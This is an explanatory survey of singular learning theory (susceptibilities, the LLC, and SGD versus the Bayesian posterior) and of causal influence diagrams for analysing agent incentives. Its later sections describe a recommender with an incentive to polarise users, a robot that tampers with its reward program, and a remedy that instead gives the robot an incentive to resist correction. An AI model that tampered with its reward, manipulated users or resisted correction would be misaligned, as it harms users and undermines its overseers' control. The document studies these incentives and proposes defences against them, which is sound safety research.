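The LLC gives one number for a network or one of its parts, and it doesn't identify the data responsible. *Susceptibilities* connect the parts to the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues, in *Structural Inference* (2025), took the idea from physics, where a magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a small magnetic field. In a neural network, the small disturbance is a change in the training data, such as adding more computer code or legal text, and the response is a change in some quantity φ averaged over the local posterior. If the change adds weight to one token in one context, the susceptibility is

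χ = −Cov( φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w) )

where ℓ is the loss on that token and L is the average loss.

With this formula, researchers don't need to retrain the model. They sample parameters from the local posterior, as for the LLC, and check whether the two quantities rise and fall together. For an attention head, φ is the rise in the average loss when only that head's weights change. A negative susceptibility means that changes to the head that worsen the model's predictions in general tend to worsen this prediction even more, which suggests that the head helps the model make it.

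Baker and colleagues collected these values into a matrix with a row for each head and a column for each token. In the 3-million-parameter model, its main patterns separated the heads responsible for induction from those that handle common phrases. Earlier work had identified both groups, so this was a fair test of the method. The 2026 paper *Towards Spectroscopy* applied susceptibilities to the 14-million-parameter language model Pythia-14M and found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens. About half matched features found in a 70-million-parameter model with sparse autoencoders, a more common tool for finding concepts in a network's internal values.

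The largest language model that Levine mentions in this line of work has 1.4 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the largest networks. Researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, found tens of thousands of candidate structures in it. Showing that the model uses any one of them still requires an experiment.

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on 16 × 16 grids. They generated grids in which each square was occupied with a probability between 0.35 and 0.6, and kept only those with a connected path of occupied squares from bottom to top. The susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn more about forming a path from sparser grids. To test this, they retrained it on data weighted towards sparser grids, and it learned to generate connected paths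 sooner, while weighting towards denser grids slowed it down.

### The Bayesian influence function

If φ is the loss on a query instead of the loss associated with a head, the same kind of covariance estimates how a training example z influences that query. Kreer and colleagues developed this estimate, called the Bayesian influence function, in 2025. Giving z slightly more weight makes parameters with a high loss on z less likely. If those parameters also have a high loss on the query, the average loss on the query falls.

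For a regular model, the method gives the classical answer, using the variance of the local posterior where the classical calculation uses the inverse Hessian. In the earlier example with the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 10, the influence of the 10 on the best-fitting number w was 6. Without the pull towards the trained value, the local posterior is a bell curve centred on 4 with a variance of 1/(2nβ). The covariance between w and the squared error on the 10 is −12 times that variance, and multiplying by −nβ gives 6.

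A singular model's Hessian has no inverse, but the covariance still exists because the pull towards w* stops the samples from drifting away along flat directions. In the example, a pull of strength γ has the same effect as adding γ/(nβ) to the Hessian, which is ordinary damping. The Bayesian version can therefore account for a curved or singular loss surface, but it still describes a neighbourhood of the trained network, so it needs the same tests against retraining as the classical version.

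### Patterning

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities in the opposite direction, to choose training data that will produce a desired internal structure. If the matrix χ converts a small change in the data, dh, into a change in the measured quantities, dμ, then the smallest data change that produces a given dμ is

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one.

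Their first experiment used the induction heads in the 3-million-parameter model. They used the susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to induction, then multiplied the weight of those tokens in the training loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models with each weighting. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Higher weights made them form earlier, and models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, compared with one or sometimes two in the unmodified models. The experiment shows that the susceptibilities found the right tokens, though it isn't very surprising that a model fails to learn induction when the loss excludes the tokens that induction helps predict.

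The second experiment is closer to an alignment problem. A transformer had to decide whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested, as "(())" is and "))((" is not. The training data left out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. The left-out sequences show which rule it learned, because only a model that counts accepts them.

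Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC of models that had learned each rule. They used the results to design two kinds of extra examples, both of which the two rules reject. The first kind is nested correctly except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and should raise the LLC of nesting models. The second has nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a poor order, and should raise the LLC of counting models. They then trained 100 new models on each dataset.

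| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the left-out sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.31 |
| With "almost nested" examples | More counting | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" examples | More nesting | 0.50 |

Both datasets moved the models in the intended direction, and with the "almost nested" examples all 100 models learned to count. These examples also changed the LLC as predicted, raising it for nesting models and hardly moving it for counting models. The "almost equal" examples were supposed to raise the LLC of counting models, but they lowered it for all models, most of all for nesting models. This still favoured nesting, but through a different mechanism from the intended one. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes very small ones.

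The result is still impressive because the added data contained no cases where the two rules disagree. But Wang and Murfet knew both rules beforehand and had trained models of each kind to measure. A developer who fears that a language model has learned the wrong goal usually has neither that knowledge nor such models.

### The argument for alignment

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) proposed two research directions, patterning and a mathematical foundation for interpretability. They observe that developers mostly align models by shaping the training data, for example by fine-tuning on good answers or training on human preferences. They argue that the data affect the structures that form inside the network, and that those structures determine how it behaves in new situations. Good test results can't show which structures formed, as with the agent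 that learned to move right instead of seeking the coin.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues then use Watanabe's formula to argue that even perfect data might not be enough. Suppose the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss, but needs many rules, exceptions and moral distinctions. A shortcut that works on most training inputs could have a slightly higher loss and a much lower LLC, like solution A in the numerical example. The posterior would put more probability on the shortcut until there was enough data. Compressing a model to run on a phone could make the problem worse, because compression trades some accuracy for simplicity.

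The mathematics allows this in Bayesian learning, provided the smaller terms in the formula cancel. That condition matters because the formula is an approximation for large n, while the posterior favours the shortcut only if n is not too large. Applying the argument to neural networks also requires the hypothesis that SGD moves between solutions during training much as the posterior does with more data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite some evidence for this hypothesis from Liam Carroll and others, who trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The transformers first approached a solution that generalised, with a lower estimated LLC, and later settled on one that had memorised the training problems, with a higher estimated LLC.

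In Carroll's experiment, however, the simpler solution was the better one. A solution with a low LLC leaves more parameters free to vary, and the theory doesn't connect this with good or bad intentions. Levine similarly points out that the theory doesn't establish whether the selected solution is the intended behaviour or a shortcut. The claim that misaligned solutions tend to be simpler rests on a separate argument about how complicated human values are. The claim is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing the LLCs of an aligned and a misaligned language model of realistic size.

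Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that a theory may be unnecessary, because trial and error has already made today's models useful and fairly well behaved. They reply that engineers also built early steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics to run them safely at higher pressures and temperatures. The second is that networks may be too complicated to understand, in which case effort would be better spent on safeguards around deployed models and on government policy. They point to recent progress in finding interpretable features, but concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

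They also name reinforcement learning as a challenge. Watanabe's theorem requires data drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but in reinforcement learning an agent's actions affect which data it sees next. Developers increasingly rely on this kind of training for their most capable models, so a theory of how data shape those models would have to cover it.

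## Does a theory of Bayesian learning apply to networks trained by gradient descent?

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner that keeps a distribution over parameters as its data grows without limit. A developer usually runs SGD once, on a fixed dataset, and gets one network. Applying the theorems to that network requires assuming that SGD ends up roughly where the posterior is concentrated, and that formulas for infinite data are accurate for the data at hand. Many of the hopes for the theory also depend on the idea that a solution with a low local learning coefficient (LLC) computes a simple function, the kind that tends to be right on new inputs. That idea is not part of the theorems, and it became the centre of a dispute in 2023.

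### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, started from the familiar puzzle of why neural networks with more parameters than training examples generalize well. We should expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 data points to predict new points badly, but a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, predicts new digits well. Redundant parameters can't be the whole explanation, because such networks can often fit random labels too. They can express many functions that generalize badly, and training somehow avoids them.

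In singular learning theory, the posterior favours solutions with a low local learning coefficient (LLC), which means fewer effective parameters. Skalse rejected the further inference that fewer effective parameters should mean a simpler function. He described a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree up to four, and gave it a single data point, y = 1 at x = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Most people would guess the constant, but Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lowest LLC, because there are more ways to move the parameters without changing that function.

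It is doubtful that he got this ranking right. One reader objected that the constant solution had the most freedom, and Murfet was at first unsure which function had the lower coefficient. But Murfet agreed that some model would behave as Skalse described, and it is easy to build one:

f(x) = a + (1 + u³) x⁴

This model gives the constant 1 at a = 1, u = −1, and x⁴ at a = 0, u = 0. Moving u from 0 to 0.1 changes the coefficient of x⁴ by only 0.001, while moving it from −1 to −0.9 changes it by 0.27. The LLC is therefore lower for x⁴ (2/3) than for the constant (1). If a Bayesian considers all values of a and u equally plausible and then learns that f(1) is exactly 1, she will give about 300 times as much weight to polynomials whose coefficients are within 0.001 of those of x⁴ as to polynomials equally close to the constant.

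The LLC measures how easily a particular model can represent a function, and a badly chosen model can make complicated functions easy to represent. Watanabe's result that the expected error is about λ/n still holds for such a model, whichever function is true. But this error vanishes as n grows, and Skalse pointed out that classical learning theory already explains good predictions from unlimited data. The puzzle is why networks predict well from limited data, where the model's built-in bias toward some functions matters.

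Murfet replied that the theory came close to explaining how a model can predict well at all with far more parameters than the classical penalty allows, apart from doubts about infinite data, SGD and some technical conditions. He granted that it does not settle a second question, which is why neural networks, among all the models that could predict well, do so on the data people care about. The theory turns this into the question of why networks have low learning coefficients on natural data, which nobody has answered. Murfet also accepted that some introductions to the theory had led readers to believe otherwise, and said he now saw its value in the study of phase transitions and emerging structure.

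By the end, the two disagreed less than the original criticism suggested. Skalse accepted that the link between the coefficient and prediction error was not trivial, and he expected low LLCs to go with simplicity in real neural networks. Another participant sketched a reason, using a model with four hidden units. If the data come from a network with only three, the model has a spare unit, which adds flat directions and makes the LLC lower than it would be for data from a four-unit network. This supports the link between low LLCs and simplicity, as long as "simple" means "computable by a small network".

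The same caution applies to the worry that training will favour a simple shortcut over the aligned solution. Even if the shortcut is easier to describe in words, its local learning coefficient (LLC) could be higher or lower than the aligned solution's, depending on the architecture.

### Does SGD find what the posterior favours?

Skalse did not consider the difference between SGD and Bayesian learning a serious objection. In 2020 he had worked with Chris Mingard and others on a paper that compared the two. They estimated how often SGD arrives at a particular function, meaning a set of answers on test inputs, and how probable a Bayesian would find the same function after seeing the training data. The two probabilities were strongly correlated. Although Murfet was defending the theory, he thought the difference was probably larger than Skalse did.

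Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who had estimated learning coefficients for modular addition with Nina Panickssery, considered the difference between SGD and sampling from the posterior more important than many people realise. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so with a modulus of 53, 50 + 10 is 7. Networks trained on it can learn the general rule, but sometimes they memorise the training examples instead. Vaintrob argued that nobody can explain this without treating the two processes as very different. Skalse answered that the memorising solution has some posterior probability, so it should turn up occasionally, and asked whether it turns up more often than the posterior implies.

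Neither gave a figure, but the free energy formula can be used to estimate how rare memorisation would be. If two solutions have the same loss and their LLCs differ by 10, the posterior odds with 1,000 data points favour the one with the lower LLC by about 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, to 1. If the actual gap is anywhere near that large and the formula is roughly right, a Bayesian sampler would never be seen memorising, and Vaintrob's point would still hold.

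Since then, mathematicians have tried to derive the connection instead of measuring it. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, treat the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material. A particle that moves freely at random travels a distance proportional to the square root of time. They found that a network's parameters late in training usually spread more slowly, as water does when it seeps through soil with narrow channels and dead ends. From this they derive the distribution that SGD settles into within a region where the LLC is roughly constant. With the friction term set to 1, its density at parameters w is proportional to

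exp( −L(w)/D )

where L is the loss and D measures how freely the parameters move. With a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior is proportional to exp(−nL(w)). Both favour a low loss, but with different sharpness, and raising the SGD density to the power nD turns it into the posterior. Statisticians call this a *tempered* version of the posterior. The mobility is

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/s)

where λ is the LLC, ξ is the length scale at which one measures the movement, and s, the *spectral dimension*, describes how quickly SGD spreads through the region.

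To test the result, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained a small network from 500 random starting points to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD landed in each cluster with that cluster's probability under an approximate posterior. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did, and tempering removed almost all of the difference. However, they chose the value of ξ that best matched the predicted distribution to the observed one, so part of the agreement comes from fitting. They also started the posterior sampler from solutions SGD had found.

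Another of their checks confirms only that the parameters spread no faster than the square root of time. The theory predicts that s is at most λ, and this held for all six language and vision models they list. But they computed s by multiplying the measured exponent of the parameters' spread by 2λ, so the LLC cancels out of the comparison. Their finding on handwritten digits is more informative. With SGD, the average LLC correlated strongly with the total distance the parameters moved. The correlation was not strong with Adam, the family of optimisers that developers use for language models.

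Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, asks what happens after a network has reached zero loss. Without noise it would stop there. Larsson adds random noise of equal strength in every direction and studies the motion as the learning rate shrinks. The loss x²y² from the previous section shows what happens. It is zero along both axes, which cross at the origin. Suppose the network is on the x-axis. Noise keeps knocking y slightly away from zero, and the slope of the loss pushes back. If β is the strength of the push relative to the noise, the average of βx²y² settles at 1/2. The slope in the x direction is 2xy², so the average push on x is

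−β × 2xy² = −(2/x) × βx²y² ≈ −1/x

The network therefore drifts towards the origin, speeding up as it approaches. The valley around the x-axis gets wider there, and the origin is the most singular point. The network stops once it reaches the origin. If the loss is x⁴y² instead, the drift is −2/x, and the network ends up on the y-axis, where the LLC is 1/4, compared with 1/2 on the x-axis.

Larsson extends this picture to any nonnegative real-analytic loss. He divides the zero-loss parameters into layers by their LLC and multiplicity, derives a candidate for the motion within each layer, and shows that the motion can leave a layer only by entering a more singular one or by exiting the region under study. He does not prove that the noisy process converges to this candidate, or that the motions in the separate layers form a single process.

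Noise can also carry a network from one zero-loss region to another across a barrier. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate how long this takes on average. They extend a formula from chemistry and physics, originally for the time a particle needs to escape from an energy well. If ε is the strength of the noise, h the height of the barrier and d the number of parameters, the mean time is approximately

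C × ε^(λ − d/2) × (log 1/ε)^(m−1) × e^(h/ε)

where λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity of the starting well. A lower coefficient means a longer stay. With ε = 0.01 and everything else equal, lowering λ by 1 makes the mean time 100 times as long. Wang and Zhu take their motivation from AI safety, where one would like to know how long a learned behaviour will last if training continues. To use the formula for that, a researcher must first show that the two wells correspond to different behaviours, since different parameters may give the same predictions.

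The three results cover different situations, and none covers the training of a modern language model.

| Result | Noise | Loss and starting point | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempered steady state | Gaussian, with large batches and a small learning rate, so that one number can summarise it | Near a critical point, in a region with a roughly constant LLC | Adaptive optimisers such as Adam; training that never settles down |
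| Drift towards singular regions | Equal in every direction and at every point | Any nonnegative real-analytic loss, starting at zero loss | ReLU networks; noise that depends on the parameters |
| Time to cross a barrier | Equal in every direction and at every point | Real-analytic loss with periodic parameters, and two zero-loss wells joined through one ordinary saddle | The chance of crossing within a given training run; the noise of real SGD |

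Equal noise everywhere is a strong assumption. SGD's noise comes from differences between the gradients of different batches. If a network has zero loss on every training example, all those gradients are zero and the noise disappears. In Larsson's equation the noise never disappears, and it is the only reason the network moves. His result therefore applies more directly to stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which deliberately adds random noise, than to ordinary SGD.

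### Can the LLC be measured reliably?

The theory could still be useful if the LLC turned out to be a good measurement, regardless of why it works. Lau and colleagues checked their estimates on deep linear networks, whose true coefficients are known. In 2025, Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland compared sampling algorithms on such networks and found that a version of Langevin dynamics that adapts its step size to each parameter did best. But success on deep linear networks doesn't show that the estimates are accurate for a transformer.

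Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that their LLC estimates changed with the batch size, and they attributed this to the estimator. The usual estimate takes the network's own loss as its baseline, which makes sense when the network is at a minimum of the loss. Halfway through training, slightly altered copies of the network can easily have a lower loss than the original. The estimate then becomes negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

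*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) reports an average estimate of −3,161 for small networks after one pass through a set of handwritten digits. From the same samples, subtracting the lowest loss among the altered copies gave 235, and subtracting the lowest loss found around the finished network gave 4,322.

An alternative is to measure how much the loss varies among the altered copies, which needs no baseline. Toru Imai proved in 2019 that this variance, suitably scaled, also gives the learning coefficient under the theory's assumptions. In practice, researchers compute each loss on a random batch, and differences between batches add to the variance. Cai proposes evaluating each copy on several batches, estimating the batch noise from the spread of the results, and subtracting it. For the loss u², whose true coefficient is 0.5, the estimate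 was 6.8 without the correction and 0.58 with it.

The correction also changed the apparent course of training. In five networks trained on the digits, the uncorrected figure fell between epochs 40 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the corrected figure reached its minimum between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose by roughly 30% to 40%. At epoch 40, batch noise made up more than three quarters of the uncorrected value. Without the correction, someone looking for stages of development would have missed the turning point.

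The meaning of the corrected figure is less clear. From epoch 40 to epoch 100 it rose by 48 at the standard search radius, by 5.5 at half that radius and by 101 at twice that radius. A slope with no curvature also produces a positive reading, which quadruples when the radius doubles. The correction doesn't fix sampling errors either. When Cai doubled the step size for the loss u², the estimate rose from 0.58 to 0.63. Cai therefore treats the result as a diagnostic for a stated radius, not as the LLC itself.

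This is a problem for studies that follow the LLC through training, because most of their measurements come from networks that are not at a minimum. A change in the estimate may still reflect a real change in the network, as other evidence confirmed for the 3-million-parameter language model. But on its own, such a change is weak evidence, especially if it depends on the radius.

### Does the theory predict grokking?

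In *grokking*, a network gets its training examples right early on but fails on new ones until, after much more training, it suddenly gets those right too. This looks like a good test for singular learning theory, since the network seems to move from a memorising solution to a simpler, general one at almost the same training loss.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives formulas for the local learning coefficient (LLC) at different stages of learning modular addition. The networks have one hidden layer, whose units square their input. For a prime modulus p and K hidden units, the memorising solution has an LLC between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. After the network has learned useful features, a typical solution has an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2.

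The explanation requires the general solution to have a lower LLC than the memorising one, but on their own these formulas give the opposite ranking in the main experiment. With p at 53 and K at 1,024, the memorising solution should have an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100, and the general solution one of about 80,900, so the theory would favour memorising. Cullen and colleagues note that the second formula is a reference value, and that a network effectively using fewer hidden units would have a lower LLC. The network would have to use no more than about a third of its units for the general solution to fall below even the upper limit for memorising. The comparison is also uneven, because the memorising formula treats the hidden layer as frozen and leaves out its parameters.

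The measurements fit the explanation better. Over 100 training runs, the average estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new examples climbed, although the estimates used only training data. Accuracy on the training examples hardly changed over this period. However, the total curvature of the loss, which is simpler to interpret, followed nearly the same path until grokking was over. After that, the LLC kept falling while the curvature rose.

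Cullen and colleagues don't claim to predict when the jump will happen. Watanabe's formula describes how the posterior changes as the amount of data grows, but in grokking the dataset stays the same during training, and nothing in the formula corresponds to training time. The theory can at most identify which solution is preferred, and even that depends here on how many hidden units the trained network really uses. The LLC peaked before the jump, so it might work as a warning sign, but it would have to predict the jump better than the curvature, which also peaked beforehand.

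A formula for crossing times, like Wang and Zhu's, is closer to what a prediction would need. To apply it, someone would have to find the memorising and general solutions in advance, show that a barrier separates them, and measure its height. The formula would not apply if there is no barrier and the network instead drifts along a connected valley of low loss, as in Larsson's equation, which may be the case.

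## How can a causal diagram show what an agent has an incentive to influence?

Howard and Matheson invented influence diagrams in the mid-1970s to help people make decisions under uncertainty. Analysts had been using decision trees, which need a separate branch for every sequence of choices and outcomes. Howard and Matheson (2005) recall in *Influence Diagram Retrospective* that these were awkward to work with. An influence diagram has only one node per variable. Their 1981 report, *Influence Diagrams*, which a journal published in 2005, presents the diagram as a description that computers can process and people without technical training can understand.

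For example, suppose a company is deciding whether to launch a product. Demand is equally likely to be high or low, and a launch would earn $10 million if it is high and lose $6 million if it is low. The diagram has a decision node for the launch, a node for demand and a utility node for profit, with arrows from the launch and demand to profit. Launching would earn $2 million on average. If the company knew demand beforehand, it would launch only when demand was high, and would earn an average of $5 million. The $3 million difference is the *value of information*, the most the company should pay for perfect market research. That research would add an arrow from demand to the decision.

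Decision analysts also calculate the *value of control*. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) quotes Ross Shachter and David Heckerman, who define it as the most one should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable. A wizard who could guarantee high demand would raise the company's expected profit from $2 million to $10 million, so control of demand is worth $8 million.

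### Why the arrows have to be causal

Knowing that two variables are correlated is enough to calculate the value of information, but not to tell what an agent could achieve by changing one of them. Suppose a user who sees polarising posts always becomes angry and clicks a lot, while a user who sees calm posts stays moderate and clicks less. The posts might raise clicks by changing the user's opinions, or they might affect opinions and clicks separately. Records of posts, opinions and clicks would look the same in both cases, but changing opinions would gain the recommender clicks only in the first case.

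*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an abstract version of this example. It notes that older influence diagrams could represent the situation either way, even under some earlier definitions of a causal diagram. Pearl's structural causal models remove the ambiguity because an arrow means that one variable appears in the equation for another. An analyst can then ask about an intervention that changes the user's opinions but not the posts, or about the counterfactual in which a particular user held different opinions but saw the same posts.

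A *causal influence diagram* combines the two approaches. Its nodes are decisions, utilities and ordinary variables, and its arrows represent direct causes and never form a loop. An arrow into a decision means the agent observes that variable before choosing. To calculate anything, the analyst also needs an equation for every variable except the decision, and a probability distribution for the background noise. The agent supplies the missing equation by choosing a *policy*, a rule for what to do given what it observes. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

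### The four incentive concepts

Everitt and colleagues define four concepts for diagrams with a single decision and give a test for each that uses only the graph. The tests depend on whether one variable can help predict another, which requires an unblocked path between them. The path can follow arrows in either direction. Knowing a variable in the middle of a chain blocks the path. In the earlier fire alarm example, someone who already knows whether there is smoke learns nothing more about the alarm from hearing that there is a fire. Knowing a common cause of two variables also blocks the path between them, but knowing a common effect unblocks it. For example, a fire and a smoke machine are unrelated until someone sees smoke, and then learning that the machine was running makes a fire less likely.

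| Concept | X has it if | The graph allows it if |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent can get more expected utility when it observes X before deciding | With an arrow added from X to the decision, an unblocked path connects X to a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and the other observations |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, changing X would change the decision in some case | A directed path runs from X to the decision, after the analyst deletes the arrows from useless observations |
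| Value of control | The agent can get more expected utility when it also chooses the equation for X | A directed path runs from X to utility, after the same deletion |
| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, the agent's decision can affect expected utility through X | A directed path runs from the decision through X to utility |

An observation is useless if it fails the test for value of information. The test applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, since an agent can't observe the consequences of a choice before making it.

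Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference between the value of information and a response incentive with an invented university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the example, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grades. Gender affects none of these. The school can therefore have value of information, but gender can't. Race can't either, because it doesn't help predict grades once the school is known.

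However, race can have a response incentive, because it affects the school and an optimal predictor may have to use the school. Some students would then get a different prediction if their race had been different, which violates a standard called *counterfactual fairness*. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates this standard with respect to a sensitive attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. A predictor that used gender would also violate it, but the objective doesn't reward using gender.

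The university could remove the response incentive by hiding the school from the predictor, but the predictions would then be less accurate. Race would also then have value of information, so the predictor would use race if it could infer race from some unexpected correlation in its other inputs. In other settings, a developer wants a response incentive. For example, an AI system should respond to its shutdown button.

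The value of control is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a chess program that would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation but has no way to bring it about. An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent's decision can influence the variable. If d is an alternative decision, let X_d be the value that X would have had under d, and let U(X_d) be the utility if X took that value while everything else followed from the actual decision. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some observations o and some alternative d give

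E[ U(X_d) | o ] ≠ E[ U | o ]

The difference between the two sides is a natural indirect effect, the quantity that mediation analysis measures.

### Working through the recommendation example

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a system that chooses which posts to show a user and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect clicks. Suppose that calm posts leave a user moderate, polarising posts make the user angry, and the number of clicks is as follows:

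| | Moderate user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 10 | 6 |
| Polarising posts | 8 | 14 |

The system gets 10 clicks if it shows calm posts and 14 if it shows polarising posts, which make the user angry, so showing polarising posts is the optimal policy. If it showed polarising posts but the user had the opinions they would have had after calm ones, it would get only 8 clicks. The two sides of the formula are therefore 8 and 14, and because they differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The incentive also determines the system's choice here, because a user who stayed moderate would click more on calm posts (10 clicks) than on polarising ones (8).

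The graph shows that such an incentive is possible without any of these numbers, because it contains the path

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The user's original opinions also affect clicks, so they can have value of control. But the system can't have an instrumental control incentive on them, because no path runs from the posts to the original opinions.

Developers can't easily stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can change the objective. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts still affect opinions, but opinions no longer affect utility, so the path from the posts through opinions to utility disappears. The model predicts 10 clicks for calm posts and 8 for polarising ones, so the system shows the calm ones, and the platform gets four fewer clicks than under the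 original objective. The system still has an incentive to show posts that the user likes, because a path runs from the posts to predicted clicks.

This works only if the predictions describe the original user. If the developers train the click model on people whom polarising posts have already angered, it will predict 14 clicks for polarising posts and 6 for calm ones. The system will then choose polarising posts again, even though its diagram has no path through opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on users who have each seen only one post. They warn more generally that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

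The redesigned system can also change opinions as a side effect. If it predicts that a moderate user will click more on polarising posts (11 clicks) than on other posts (8 clicks), it will show the polarising ones, and the user will become angry anyway. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* points out that the arrow from posts to opinions is still there, and describes the redesigned system as somewhat myopic. In the comment's example, the system ignores how a first post about pandas would change the user's tastes, so it shows a series of cat posts instead.

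Removing the incentive can make things worse. Suppose a moderate user would click on 11 polarising posts, but an angry user would click on only 3. A system rewarded for actual clicks would show calm posts to keep the user moderate. The redesigned system would show polarising posts, because it has no incentive to change or protect the user's opinions. In the 2020 paper, Carey and colleagues called the concept a "control incentive". The later name, "instrumental control incentive", makes it clearer that the concept covers only influence that the agent can use to gain utility.

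### What the graph can and cannot establish

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are *sound* and *complete*. Soundness means that if a graph fails the test, no choice of equations can produce the incentive. The soundness proof for an instrumental control incentive has two cases. If no directed path runs from the decision to X, a different decision leaves X unchanged. If none runs from X to utility, changing X leaves utility unchanged. In both cases U(X_d) equals U, so there is no incentive.

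Completeness means that if a graph passes the test, at least one choice of equations produces the incentive. The proof constructs equations in which every variable is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. In the recommendation example, opinions copy the posts and clicks copy opinions. The optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If opinions took the value they would have had under decision 0, utility would be 0, so the incentive exists.

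Therefore, no test that uses only the graph could rule out more. Earlier researchers had shown that the test for value of information was sound, but Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof that it is complete. An attempted proof from 1999 used a slightly different test which, taken literally, would miss the high school in the grade example.

A completeness proof only has to find one set of equations that fits the graph and produces the incentive, and the real equations may be different. An arrow from posts to opinions means only that posts may affect opinions. If this user's opinions never change, the graph still passes the test, but the system has no incentive to influence them. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. It would look the same whether changing the user's opinions gained the system six clicks or a thousandth of a click. A developer can use the tests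 to rule incentives out, but needs data or further assumptions to confirm that one exists.

An analyst needs a correct graph even to rule an incentive out. If the graph leaves out the arrow from opinions to clicks, the test will wrongly find no incentive to influence opinions. An arrow can also hide an intermediate variable. If posts affect clicks partly through the user's mood and the graph has no node for mood, nobody will test for an incentive to change it. Everitt and colleagues argue that this problem is smaller in system design, where many causal relationships follow from the designers' own choices. They also acknowledge that causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

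### Reward tampering

The same analysis applies to a longer-standing worry in AI safety, that an advanced system might get more reward by interfering with the process that produces it. Everitt and Marcus Hutter examined this problem, called *reward tampering*, with causal influence diagrams in 2019. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a point for every clean room, and the program that counts the points runs on a computer the robot can reach. Its actions affect both the rooms and the program, and both affect the reward. The graph therefore contains the path

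action → reward program → reward

and the robot can have an instrumental control incentive on the program. Cleaning all 20 rooms earns 20 points, but editing the program to award 1,000 points per room earns more after cleaning just one.

A possible remedy is to have the robot predict the results of each plan and score them with the current version of the program. The robot then gains nothing by editing the program, since the current version gives no points for edits. In the diagram, the later version of the program no longer affects utility directly.

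An indirect path may remain if the robot plans several steps ahead, because it may expect its later decisions to follow whatever program is running by then. If its developers want to reprogram it to guard the building, it can predict that fewer rooms will get cleaned, which its current program scores as a loss. The path now runs from the robot's action through the later program and the robot's later decisions to the number of clean rooms. The remedy that removed the robot's incentive to cheat has therefore given it an incentive to resist correction.

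The developers can remove this path too, by making the robot plan as if it will always follow the current program, so that it has no incentive to prevent changes to the program. But it will plan badly whenever a change is coming, for instance by starting jobs it will later abandon, and it has no reason to protect the program from accidental damage. Both versions also need a model that accurately predicts the results of actions, and neither helps if the original program rewarded the wrong thing.

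### Path-specific objectives

Scoring a recommender by its predicted clicks is close to a more general method. In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed *path-specific objectives*, which reward an agent for the effects of its decision along some paths but not others. The designer chooses a default decision, d₀, and calculates utility as if the protected variable had the value it would take under that default. For the recommender, the score for showing posts d is

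clicks(d, opinions under d₀)

Opinions under the default decision d₀ don't depend on the actual decision, so the forbidden path disappears. If the default is calm posts, polarising posts score 8 and calm posts score 10.

A similar idea already existed in fairness research. Carey and colleagues describe *path-specific counterfactual fairness*, which treats the influence of a sensitive attribute as unfair only along certain paths. For example, someone might accept that race affects a predicted accident risk through a person's address, if address is a reasonable input to the prediction.

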